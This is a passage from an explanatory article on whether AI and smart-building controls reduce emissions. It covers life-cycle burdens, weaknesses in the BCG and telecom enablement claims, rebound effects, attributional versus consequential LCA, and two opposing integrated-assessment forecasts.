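The trade-off between control and equipment also appears in France. In *Evaluation of the environmental benefits of energy management systems*, Wagner, Heinrich and Ruellan simulated four heating controls in three kinds of household and subtracted each system's life-cycle burden from its heating saving. More complex controls always improved the heating results but didn't always reduce the total impact. The best system depended on the household and on whether impact was measured in greenhouse gases or primary energy.

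So an engineer who judges a control system by heating alone will tend to add sensors past the point where they help. The choice of sensor matters too. Vakalis and colleagues quote 1.2 W for a typical home sensor on Wi-Fi and 0.001 W for one on a low-energy network. Over a year, 20 Wi-Fi sensors would use about 210 kWh and 20 low-energy sensors less than 0.2 kWh. The low-energy sensors may also need a hub that draws 1.4 W, or about 12 kWh a year.

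Automation can account for a noticeable share of energy use in larger buildings. The same review cites measurements from five Swiss schools and an office, where room automation used an estimated 3 to 9% of the energy that a standard efficient building uses. A control system in a building like this has to save more energy than that to reduce the building's total use.

### How the studies arrive at the saving

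Most of the smart-home assessments use an inventory to calculate the equipment's burden but assume or model the saving. Tippe and colleagues found that researchers commonly applied an expected percentage reduction to a country's average energy use. None of the ten studies used any of the behavioural theories that an earlier paper on LCA methods had recommended.

A 2021 study of German smart meters by Weigel and co-authors shows how sensitive the result can be to the assumed energy saving. A smart meter emitted 558 kg over its lifetime and a conventional one 211 kg, a difference of about 17 kg a year over 20 years. The researchers took an average energy saving of 1.8% from a government study. For a household that uses 3,500 kWh a year at 0.3 kg per kWh (invented figures), that would avoid 19 kg a year, just above the extra 17 kg. With a saving of 1.5%, the smart meter would increase emissions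 slightly.

Weigel and co-authors nevertheless calculated a national reduction of 23.9 million tonnes over 20 years. Their figure also includes savings that smart meters make possible elsewhere in the energy system, which the household calculation leaves out. Both results may be correct, but the national figure doesn't show that an individual meter offsets its own environmental impact by changing how its owner behaves.

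Models can overestimate heating savings by ignoring comfort. In a 2018 study of smart temperature control, Scheepens and Vogtländer calculated that heating demand could fall by 14.5 to 40%. They considered 40% unrealistic because heating systems take time to warm a room, and residents who come home early to a cold house will override the controls.

More recent work often still reports only the gross saving. *A Simple Physics-Informed Assessment of Smart Thermostat Strategies for Luxembourg’s Single-Family Homes* (Arabzadeh and Frank, 2025) uses a model to estimate that heating only when people are at home would cut demand by 12.9%. Encouraging residents to use less heat would save 9.8%, or 7.6% if they also opened windows. The 12.9% would be well above the German break-even figure, but a Luxembourg house may need more devices than a German flat, and the occupants may not behave as the model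 assumes.

*From Smart Locks to Wise Locks*, a study of electronic door locks, does count the equipment's own footprint. It reports that closing off unused parts of a building would cut operating energy by 9 to 14% and carbon emissions by 7.5 to 17.6 kg per square metre, compared with normal operation. The locks account for about 2 tonnes of embodied carbon, which the savings offset within a few months. If the reductions are yearly, a building of 1,000 m² would avoid at least 7.5 tonnes a year and offset the locks' carbon in about three months. The strategy works only where people can use the space flexibly, and much of the saving comes from moving them into fewer rooms, so a caretaker with a timetable and ordinary keys might achieve part of it.

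AIOTI's factory-inspection study and the campus calculation by Xu and colleagues also set a burden for the AI equipment against savings that were assumed.

A building's owner could also spend the money on refurbishment instead of controls. *Assessing and comparing the environmental impact of smart residential buildings* describes a comparison between an old building with connected devices and a refurbished building without them. The refurbished building is a strict and useful baseline for judging the AI, because insulation keeps working after the software stops receiving updates.

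### The claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10%

The best-known figure for AI's benefits, that it could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, has a much weaker basis than the smart-home studies. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, which wrote that AI could achieve this cut "by scaling currently proven applications and technology". BCG compared the cut with the total annual emissions of the European Union, and repeated the range in a 2023 report that Google commissioned.

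BCG supports the number by citing its experience with clients and with using AI to improve existing processes. The 2023 report describes the kinds of projects in more detail, but according to Luccioni and colleagues, neither report shows how BCG got from individual projects to a worldwide total. They argue that extending such results to the whole planet has no scientific basis. A proper calculation would need a reference scenario, an analysis of the consequences and an allowance for rebound effects, as L.1480 requires. They add that many emission cuts depend on social and political changes that a more efficient process can't bring about.

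BCG's figure describes potential savings, so it isn't refuted if emissions don't fall by that much. Savings of several per cent at a particular site are believable. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates of savings of up to 8% of energy in light industry and 20% in transport. Extrapolating from individual sites is difficult because a company that hires consultants to reduce its energy use probably has more waste to remove, and better data, than one that doesn't.

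A rough calculation shows what the global claim requires. Suppose that AI could help run processes that produce half the world's emissions, that 30% of operators adopt it, and that each cuts emissions from those processes by 10%. Global emissions would fall by 1.5%. Even a 5% fall would require every operator to adopt it.

If AI cut global emissions by 10%, the upper end of BCG's range, its own emissions would hardly matter. Global emissions are about 50 billion tonnes a year, so the saving would be 5 billion tonnes. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a projection of 320 million tonnes for all the world's data centres in 2030, and AI accounts for only part of that. If the actual saving were 1.5%, or 750 million tonnes, AI's emissions could cancel a substantial share of it. How much those emissions matter therefore depends on the size of the gross saving, which is the figure BCG justifies least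 in its reports.

The number has since appeared in research papers and news articles, some of which cite it as evidence that AI's potential effect on the climate is overwhelmingly positive. Their readers cannot easily tell that it began as a consultancy's estimate.

### The same errors in telecom operators' claims

Telecom companies were publishing similar claims long before the current interest in AI. *The greenhouse gas (GHG) reduction potential of ICT* (Bieser, Coroamă and colleagues, 2024) examined the claims of eight large operators. Many operators report an "enablement factor", the ratio of the emissions their customers supposedly avoid to the company's own emissions. For 2020, the factors included 2.9 for Swisscom, 3.1 for BT, 5.4 for AT&T, 7.1 for Deutsche Telekom and 10.5 for NTT.

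This is a larger difference than one would expect between companies that sell much the same services. The operators don't publish their detailed calculations, so Bieser and colleagues could not recalculate the results, but they found several reasons to think the claims are too high.

Operators count only the services that they expect to reduce emissions. They include video calls but not personalised advertising, which uses the same networks and can increase consumption. The list also tends to grow, which can raise the factor even if customers do nothing new. Vodafone's most recent count had 28 services, up from 13 in the one before, and its factor rose from 4.4 in 2021 to 25.7 in 2023. Vodafone attributes the rise mainly to smart logistics and vehicle fleet management.

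Some items don't belong on the list. BT counted the emissions it saved by making its SIM cards smaller. Smaller cards reduce BT's own footprint, so the saving is a first-order effect, not emissions that customers avoid by using the network.

The baselines are also weak. BT used a 2011 survey of remote working and assumed that people would otherwise have travelled to the office on every day they worked at home. But some may have chosen a distant home or employer because they could work remotely, and without that option they might have lived closer to work and commuted less.

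Several operators also claim the whole saving from a service that depends on other companies. If a video call avoids 100 kg of travel emissions, the network operator, the software company and the laptop maker could each claim 100 kg, and adding up their reports would give 300 kg. The problem is worse for electric cars, where a mobile connection may do little more than monitor the vehicle and most of the saving comes from the battery and motor. Bieser and colleagues still regard claiming the full amount as the most practical rule, as long as the operator contributes substantially, explains the role of other companies and nobody adds the claims together.

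Double counting can happen within one company too. Vodafone counts savings from electric vehicles, conference calls, navigation and smart parking, all of which reduce emissions from road transport. A trip replaced by a conference call can't also save fuel through better navigation. Of the eight operators, only AT&T states that it systematically removes such overlaps.

The factor can mislead because it rises when an operator cuts its own emissions, even if its customers avoid no more than before. An operator that emits 100 tonnes while its customers avoid 300 has a factor of 3. If it halves its own emissions, the factor doubles to 6. As its emissions approach zero, the factor grows without limit. Verizon and AT&T gave this as a reason for replacing their target factors with targets in tonnes.

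AI companies could make every one of these mistakes. Bieser and colleagues recommend assessing all services, including harmful ones, and describing savings as "potentials" unless the company has measured them. They also recommend an independent review, but note that a reviewer paid by the company isn't fully independent.

### Where the AI's burden decides the result

The AI's footprint is usually small when a modest amount of equipment controls a large flow of energy or fuel. The campus laboratory had to save only 0.2% to break even. Without AI, the delivery company in the earlier example would burn 95,000 litres of diesel, emitting roughly 257 tonnes at 2.7 kg a litre. If its AI service emitted 1.2 tonnes, like the smart building's, it would break even at a saving of about 0.5%. In cases like these, even a large error in the AI's footprint would not change whether the AI reduces emissions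 overall.

Detecting methane leaks is a more extreme case. Suppose a leak releases 1 kg of methane an hour, and each kilogram warms the climate as much as 30 kg of carbon dioxide. Over a year, the leak emits about 263 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, far more than a small AI service would. But if a routine inspection would have found the leak a month later, the AI avoids only 22 tonnes, and if nobody repairs it, the AI avoids nothing. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) likewise says that the benefit exists only if the leak would otherwise have persisted and a repair follows.

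When many devices each control a small flow, the devices' own impacts can determine whether the system has a net benefit. Single homes are the clearest example, particularly well-insulated ones and those with clean electricity or good ordinary controls. The system in the German flat breaks even at a saving of about 4%, so a 3% saving would leave a net burden and a 6% saving would give a net benefit. An assessment of such a home has to count every sensor and hub, including their standby power and replacements.

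The equipment's metal use and toxicity can outweigh the savings in those categories even when the system has a net climate benefit, as in the German smart home. Saving gas does little to offset these impacts from the mining and chip-making behind a new thermostat, so saving more heating energy may not help much. Reusing existing sensors or making them last longer would reduce these impacts directly.

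Many uses of AI, such as the entertainment, marketing and recommendations that Rottenberg and colleagues mention, have no environmental saving to offset their burden. Unless the AI replaces something more polluting, even a small first-order burden adds to total emissions.

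## Higher-order effects and deployment at scale

The smart building's net saving of 1,800 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent a year holds only if the AI changes the heating and nothing else. Ligozat and colleagues regard such gains as only potential, because they assume in their formula that AI improves or replaces an existing application, "all other things being equal". In practice, lower heating bills leave the residents with money to use elsewhere. And if thousands of buildings install the same AI, someone has to build servers and perhaps power stations for it.

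### Rebound

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report from the German Informatics Society, divides rebound effects into direct, indirect and economy-wide.

Direct rebound means using more of whatever became more efficient. In the smart building, the residents might turn up the heating. A building loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. If the outside averages 5 °C during the heating season and the rooms are at 20 °C, each extra degree adds about a fifteenth, or 1,130 kg, to the 17,000 kg that the heating emits. At 21 °C, the net saving falls from 1,800 kg to about 670 kg. At 22 °C, the building emits about 470 kg more than before it had the AI.

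That extra warmth may be worth having, especially for residents who used to be cold.

Indirect rebound occurs when people spend the savings on something else. Suppose the residents save €1,000 a year after paying for the AI, and that ordinary shopping emits 0.3 kg per euro and flying 1.5 kg (invented figures). Spending the money on shopping would add 300 kg and leave a net saving of 1,500 kg, while spending it on flights would add 1,500 kg and leave 300 kg. Saving time can have the same effect, as in Schön and colleagues' example of a household robot that frees its owner to travel or shop.

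If the AI subscription costs as much as the gas it saves, the residents have no extra money to spend. The supplier does, like the seller in AIOTI's wind-turbine study.

Studies often express rebound as a share $R$ of the gross saving. With a gross saving $G$ and an AI burden $A$,

$$\text{net saving} = (1 - R)G - A$$

For the smart building, $G$ is 3,000 kg and $A$ is 1,200 kg:

| Share of the gross saving lost to rebound | Net saving (kg a year) |
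|---|---|
| 0% | 1,800 |
| 10% | 1,500 |
| 30% | 900 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 80% | −600 |

A 30% rebound cancels half of the net saving, because the AI equipment's burden stays the same however the residents behave. The break-even rebound is $1 - A/G$, where $A$ is the AI's burden and $G$ is the gross saving. It is 60% here and about 97% for the campus laboratory, whose AI emits about 21 tonnes a year and avoids 745.

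An analyst also has to state what the rebound percentage is measured against. If it is measured against the net saving, as in ETSI's video-meeting example, a 30% rebound leaves the smart building with a saving of 1,260 kg instead of 900 kg.

Schön and colleagues treat rebound and Jevons' paradox as the same thing. The paradox is named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal. Economists usually reserve the term for a rebound above 100%, where total consumption rises. The distinction matters because an estimated saving only needs to be reduced if the rebound is 20%, but disappears if it is 120%.

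Efficiency gains in AI can also cause rebound effects. Schön and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Meta's researchers reported that the company's electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains, partly because those gains encouraged new uses. Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Plateau That Never Comes*, argue that lower energy per query is therefore a poor guide to a company's total energy use. The energy used by Google's median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year, but a 33-fold increase in prompts would cancel that improvement.

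### Self-driving cars and the distance people travel

Some effects go beyond people using up what a service saves. Self-driving cars could make it easier to share vehicles, or to drive close together and reduce air resistance. Ligozat and colleagues warn that the cars could also transform travel in ways that harm the environment. Someone who can work or sleep on the way might accept a job much further from home, and an owner might send the car back empty to avoid paying for parking.

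He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, use a formula that suits this case. If AI cuts the energy per kilometre by a fraction $\eta$ and people travel further by a fraction $\varepsilon$, energy use changes by a factor of $(1-\eta)(1+\varepsilon)$. It stays the same when

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

If a car uses 20% less energy per kilometre, driving it 25% further cancels the saving. He and colleagues cite projections that autonomous services could increase distance travelled by up to 60%, and an increase that large would raise this car's total energy use by 28%.

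The symbol $\varepsilon$ is easy to confuse with $R$. In this example, 25% more driving is a rebound of 100%, because it cancels the whole saving. He and colleagues also cite a long-run rebound of about 32% for road transport. By the usual definition, 32% of the saving is lost and the car still uses 13.6% less energy. Misreading the figure as 32% more driving would instead give a 5.6% increase in energy use.

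To include the extra distance, an assessment needs a functional unit such as "one household's travel for a year", which also covers any train journeys that the car replaces.

### Attributional and consequential LCA

The smart building's basic result comes from an attributional LCA, which divides up existing environmental burdens. A consequential LCA estimates how a particular decision would change those burdens.

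Electricity shows the difference most clearly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a grid supplies 1,000 MWh in one hour. Wind and nuclear plants produce 700 MWh with no emissions, and gas plants produce 300 MWh at 450 kg of carbon dioxide per MWh. A new AI data centre then draws 10 MWh. The wind and nuclear plants are already producing all they can, so the gas plants supply the extra electricity.

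| Method | Emissions per MWh | Emissions for the AI's 10 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Attributional: the grid's average | 138 kg | 1.4 tonnes |
| Consequential: the plants that respond (marginal) | 450 kg | 4.5 tonnes |

The data centre causes 4.5 tonnes of emissions. The attributional method assigns it 1.4 tonnes and spreads the other 3.1 tonnes over the existing customers, whose average emissions rise from 135 to 138 kg per MWh.

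The marginal figure is the right one for deciding whether to build the data centre, but not for dividing the grid's emissions among customers. If every customer used 450 kg per MWh, their footprints would add up to about 455 tonnes, but the grid emits only 140 tonnes. A company's annual accounts therefore need an average figure.

Mixing the two methods can exaggerate a saving. Suppose an AI uses 5 MWh of this electricity and saves 10 MWh. Using the marginal rate for both gives a net saving of 2.25 tonnes. Using the marginal rate for the saving but the average rate for the AI's own electricity gives 3.8 tonnes.

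The number of buildings that install the AI also matters. If one building installs it, the AI might run on a server with room to spare and use a model that already exists. The decision then causes only the thermostats and some extra electricity. If 10,000 buildings install it, somebody has to make 5,000 servers (each server has room for two programs) and keep them running. At 450 kg per MWh, the burden per building is:

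| Item | One building (kg a year) | Each of 10,000 buildings (kg a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostats, manufacture and disposal | 80 | 80 |
| Electricity | 788 | 1,261 |
| Server, manufacture and disposal | 0 | 188 |
| Training | 0 | under 1 |
| Total | 868 | about 1,530 |

Compared with constant heating, the net saving is about 2,130 kg for the single building and 1,470 kg for each of the 10,000. A pilot project can therefore overstate the saving per building at scale, even with perfect measurements, because spare equipment runs out.

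Ligozat and colleagues argue that widespread AI could greatly increase demand for energy and for materials such as lithium and cobalt. Mining companies might open mines with poorer ore, and power companies might use more fossil fuel. The environmental burden would then rise faster than the number of devices. If ore contains half as much metal, for example, a mining company has to dig up twice as much of it for each kilogram of metal. Ligozat and colleagues conclude that analysts should use a consequential method for large deployments, instead of the attributional method used in the rest of their framework.

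They concede that the consequential method is "much more complex", which makes it expensive. An attributional study of a thermostat needs a parts list and a database of emissions. A consequential study of a million thermostats also needs models of the electricity, metals and housing markets, which a small developer can't afford.

The results are also more uncertain. Over one hour, an engineer can often work out which power station responds to extra demand. Over ten years, the answer depends on which power stations people build, and competent teams could defend different assumptions about that. A data centre that uses 100 GWh a year causes about 45,000 tonnes of emissions a year if it leads to a new gas plant, but almost none if it leads to a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built.

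For a national programme, these objections seem to justify publishing several scenarios rather than returning to the average, which would answer a different question more precisely. For one building, a full market model would cost more than the decision is worth. Checking for spare equipment and the likely marginal power source captures most of the difference.

### How much L.1480 requires

Recommendation L.1480 lets the analyst choose how far to pursue higher-order effects. AIOTI reproduces the wording of its three tiers from the 2025 revision, and Canet gives the data requirements:

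| | Net second-order effect | Higher-order effects | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Must assess | Must assess, with numbers if these would be robust and otherwise in words | As specific as possible |
| Tier 2 | Must assess | Must identify, but need not estimate their size | As specific as possible |
| Tier 3 | Must consider | Should identify | Rough screening data |

All three tiers cover the full life cycle. Within each tier, the same rule applies to higher-order effects and to contextual factors, meaning local circumstances that affect the result. Tier 3 uses "should" for these, which marks a recommendation, so a Tier 3 study can comply without mentioning rebound.

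The choice of tier can change the reported saving. Orange's study of remote working, which Canet presents as Tier 1, reported a net saving of 111 tonnes. If the extra trips, continued commuting and home heating all count as higher-order effects, a Tier 2 study of the same staff could list them without figures and report a saving of 180.8 tonnes. Even a Tier 1 study may contain no figure for rebound, so a reader has to check which effects the analyst quantified.

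L.1480 also allows assessments before, during or after the use of a digital product. Before installation, any figure for rebound is a forecast, because the analyst can observe residents turning up the heating only once they have had the AI for a while.

Recommendation L.1801 and its ETSI counterpart therefore advise analysts to monitor higher-order effects over time. ETSI says this may matter more for AI than for other digital products because AI changes quickly and could greatly affect how society is organised and how it relates to the environment. ETSI also describes these effects as partly delayed, because they arise as suppliers, raw material producers and others adapt to the AI. In its example of programmers who use AI, the new products come after the code is written.

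ETSI again uses "should" and sets no interval, duration or budget. For the smart building, an analyst could record room temperatures and gas use each winter and ask residents what they do with the savings.

After five years, the monitored building may have new tenants and windows, and the gas price may have changed, so it becomes harder to say what would have happened without the AI. Monitoring one building also cannot detect a new mine or a change in national travel habits.

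### A forecast that AI raises emissions

Economists study effects on that scale with integrated assessment models, which link the economy, emissions, warming and the damage from warming in one set of equations. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, released in August 2026, Ye, Tol and Wang added AI to DICE-2023, one of the best known of these models.

In simplified form, the model calculates emissions before any climate policy as

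$$E = (1-\Omega)(\sigma K + \sigma_{AI} K_{AI})$$

Here $K$ is the value of ordinary capital, such as factories and vehicles, and $K_{AI}$ is the value of AI capital, such as data centres. The two $\sigma$ terms are the emissions per dollar of each type of capital, and the AI term is higher. $\Omega$ is the share of emissions that AI applications avoid.

These terms correspond roughly to the three orders of effect. $\sigma_{AI}K_{AI}$ is the first-order burden and $\Omega$ is the second-order saving. The higher-order effect comes through $K$, because AI speeds up innovation and automates work, which makes the economy grow faster and adds more factories and vehicles. AI also helps society adapt to a warmer climate, which reduces the damage from a given amount of warming.

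Ye and colleagues ran two scenarios, one in which AI affects growth modestly, as earlier information technology did, and one in which it causes a new industrial revolution. Both initially assume weak climate policy, with a global carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020 that rises by 2.5% a year to about $43 by 2100.

| | No AI | AI like earlier IT | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
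| Yearly growth in output per person by 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100, weak policy (billion tonnes of CO2) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Highest warming this century, weak policy | 3.4 °C | 3.5 °C | 4.2 °C |
| Highest warming this century, optimal carbon tax | 2.6 °C | 2.8 °C | 3.3 °C |

The optimal tax, which maximises welfare in the model, reduces warming a great deal, but the world is still warmer with AI than without it. In the modest scenario, this is partly because AI makes adaptation easier, which lowers the optimal tax (to $105 a tonne in 2050, from $132). The difference disappears only when Ye and colleagues cap warming at 2 °C. All three worlds then stay within the limit, but cutting AI's extra emissions adds to the cost.

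In the study, AI's economic gains still exceed its climate costs under weak policy. The climate costs cancel about a fifth of the gains in the modest scenario and about a quarter in the other. With a much harsher estimate of the damage from warming, however, the climate costs exceed the gains in the modest scenario.

### What drives the forecast

In the modest scenario, faster growth adds 12.8 billion tonnes of emissions in 2100 and computing adds 9.9 billion. Total emissions rise by only 14.4 billion tonnes, which implies that applications of AI avoid roughly 8 billion, or about a tenth of what emissions would be without them. Ye and colleagues calculate that for AI to cause no net increase in emissions, applications would have to cut the economy's carbon intensity by around 28% in this scenario and by 90% in the industrial-revolution scenario.

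An economy that grows 0.3 percentage points faster each year for 50 years ends up about 16% larger than it otherwise would have been. If emissions per dollar of output stay the same, emissions are also about 16% higher. With an extra 2.3 percentage points of annual growth, the economy would be about three times as large.

The computing figure looks less reliable. Ye and colleagues set the AI sector's initial emissions at 220 million tonnes, based on published estimates for around 2020 that range from 38 to 330 million. By 2100, emissions are 45 times as high in the modest scenario and more than 180 times as high in the industrial-revolution scenario. The model has no separate energy sector, so it can't simulate data centres switching from gas to solar power. It represents such changes only through an assumed rate at which AI capital becomes cleaner. In the industrial-revolution scenario,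 this rate affects warming more than the assumed savings from AI applications do.

The result also depends on the model's weak carbon price, under which emissions reach 61.8 billion tonnes a year in 2100 even without AI. Faster growth would add far less to emissions in a world that had largely stopped burning fossil fuels by then.

### A forecast that AI lowers emissions

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, reach the opposite result. They work at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq, and they estimate what AI could save in 2035 in three sectors:

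| Sector | What AI does | Saving (billion tonnes of CO2e a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Gets up to 20% more output from solar and wind plants | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Makes alternative proteins tastier and cheaper | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Increases sharing and speeds up the switch to electric | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2–5.4 |

The electricity that data centres use for all kinds of AI is estimated to emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year. Subtracting these emissions from the estimated savings gives a net reduction of 1.6 to 5.0 billion tonnes a year.

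The estimated savings come from scoring how affordable, attractive and accessible each low-carbon product would be with and without AI, then converting the scores into market shares using adoption curves from similar technologies. In the most ambitious case, AI raises the market share of alternative proteins from 8–14% to 27–50%. The food savings in that case make up more than half of the upper total, and they depend on diners' choices as much as on AI. But even with no savings from food, the other two sectors would avoid 2.3 billion tonnes, more than the highest figure for data centres.

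For the data centres, Stern and colleagues multiply electricity use by the world's average grid emissions per kilowatt-hour. A consequential study would instead use marginal emissions, which come from the power stations that meet the new demand. Even if those stations emitted 50% more than the average, the upper figure would rise from 1.6 to 2.4 billion tonnes, still below the lowest estimate of the savings.

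More importantly, Stern and colleagues leave out rebound, economic growth and AI's effects on emission-intensive activities, such as making oil cheaper to produce. They note that some rebound could help the climate, for instance if energy savings made it possible to run carbon capture. They also criticize earlier estimates, including Boston Consulting Group's 5 to 10%, because their methods were not fully disclosed. They describe their own method in an annex but provide the data only on request.

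### Why the two forecasts differ

The studies hardly disagree about the direct savings. Ye and colleagues assume that applications of AI avoid 3 billion tonnes in 2035, a figure they placed midway between the estimates of Stern and colleagues and the International Energy Agency. It is only slightly below Stern's lower total. The opposite results come from what each study adds to those savings:

| | Stern and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
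|---|---|---|
| Year of the main result | 2035 | 2100 |
| Climate policy without AI | Governments' announced pledges | A low carbon price |
| Computing (billion tonnes) | +0.4 to +1.6 | +9.9 or +40.4 |
| Faster growth (billion tonnes) | Left out | +12.8 or +21.2 |
| Net effect (billion tonnes) | −1.6 to −5.0 | +14.4 or +49.3 |

Both could be right, because AI could lower emissions in 2035 but raise them by 2100 as growth accumulates over decades. In the industrial-revolution scenario, emissions from the rest of the economy fall for a time because AI draws investment away from other industries.

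Stern and colleagues estimate what selected AI applications could achieve if people adopt them, which is useful for deciding where to direct AI. Their estimate includes the computing for every use of AI but the consequences of only a few helpful ones, so it doesn't measure AI's net effect. Ye and colleagues include the growth that this estimate omits, but their totals depend on an economic forecast for 2100 that nobody can check.

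He and colleagues looked at the United States sector by sector, measuring energy instead of emissions. They estimated how much of the work in each sector AI could affect, how much energy that would save and how far activity would grow in response. At full adoption, with the data centres themselves left out, they found:

| Sector | Change in yearly energy use (TWh) |
|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | −64 |
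| Industry | +366 |
| Commercial transport | +328 |
| Total | about +630 |

The total is about 6% of the energy these sectors use, and more than three times the 176 TWh of electricity that US data centres used in 2023. The estimate ranges from about 150 to 1,210 TWh, and a more cautious way of converting the rebound figures halves the central estimate.

The differences between sectors come mainly from demand. Commercial buildings save energy because cheaper heating control doesn't make companies want many more offices, whereas cheaper manufacturing and freight lead to more goods and journeys. He and colleagues report that energy use in both industry and transport rises in over 99% of their simulations, but this figure reflects the ranges they assumed and isn't a probability. They borrowed rebound estimates from other technologies because none existed for AI in these sectors. Some came from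 ride-hailing and private self-driving cars, which may be poor guides to rail freight or shipping. They recommend that national energy surveys include questions for factories, freight companies and building owners about their use of AI, which would let researchers replace the borrowed estimates with measurements.
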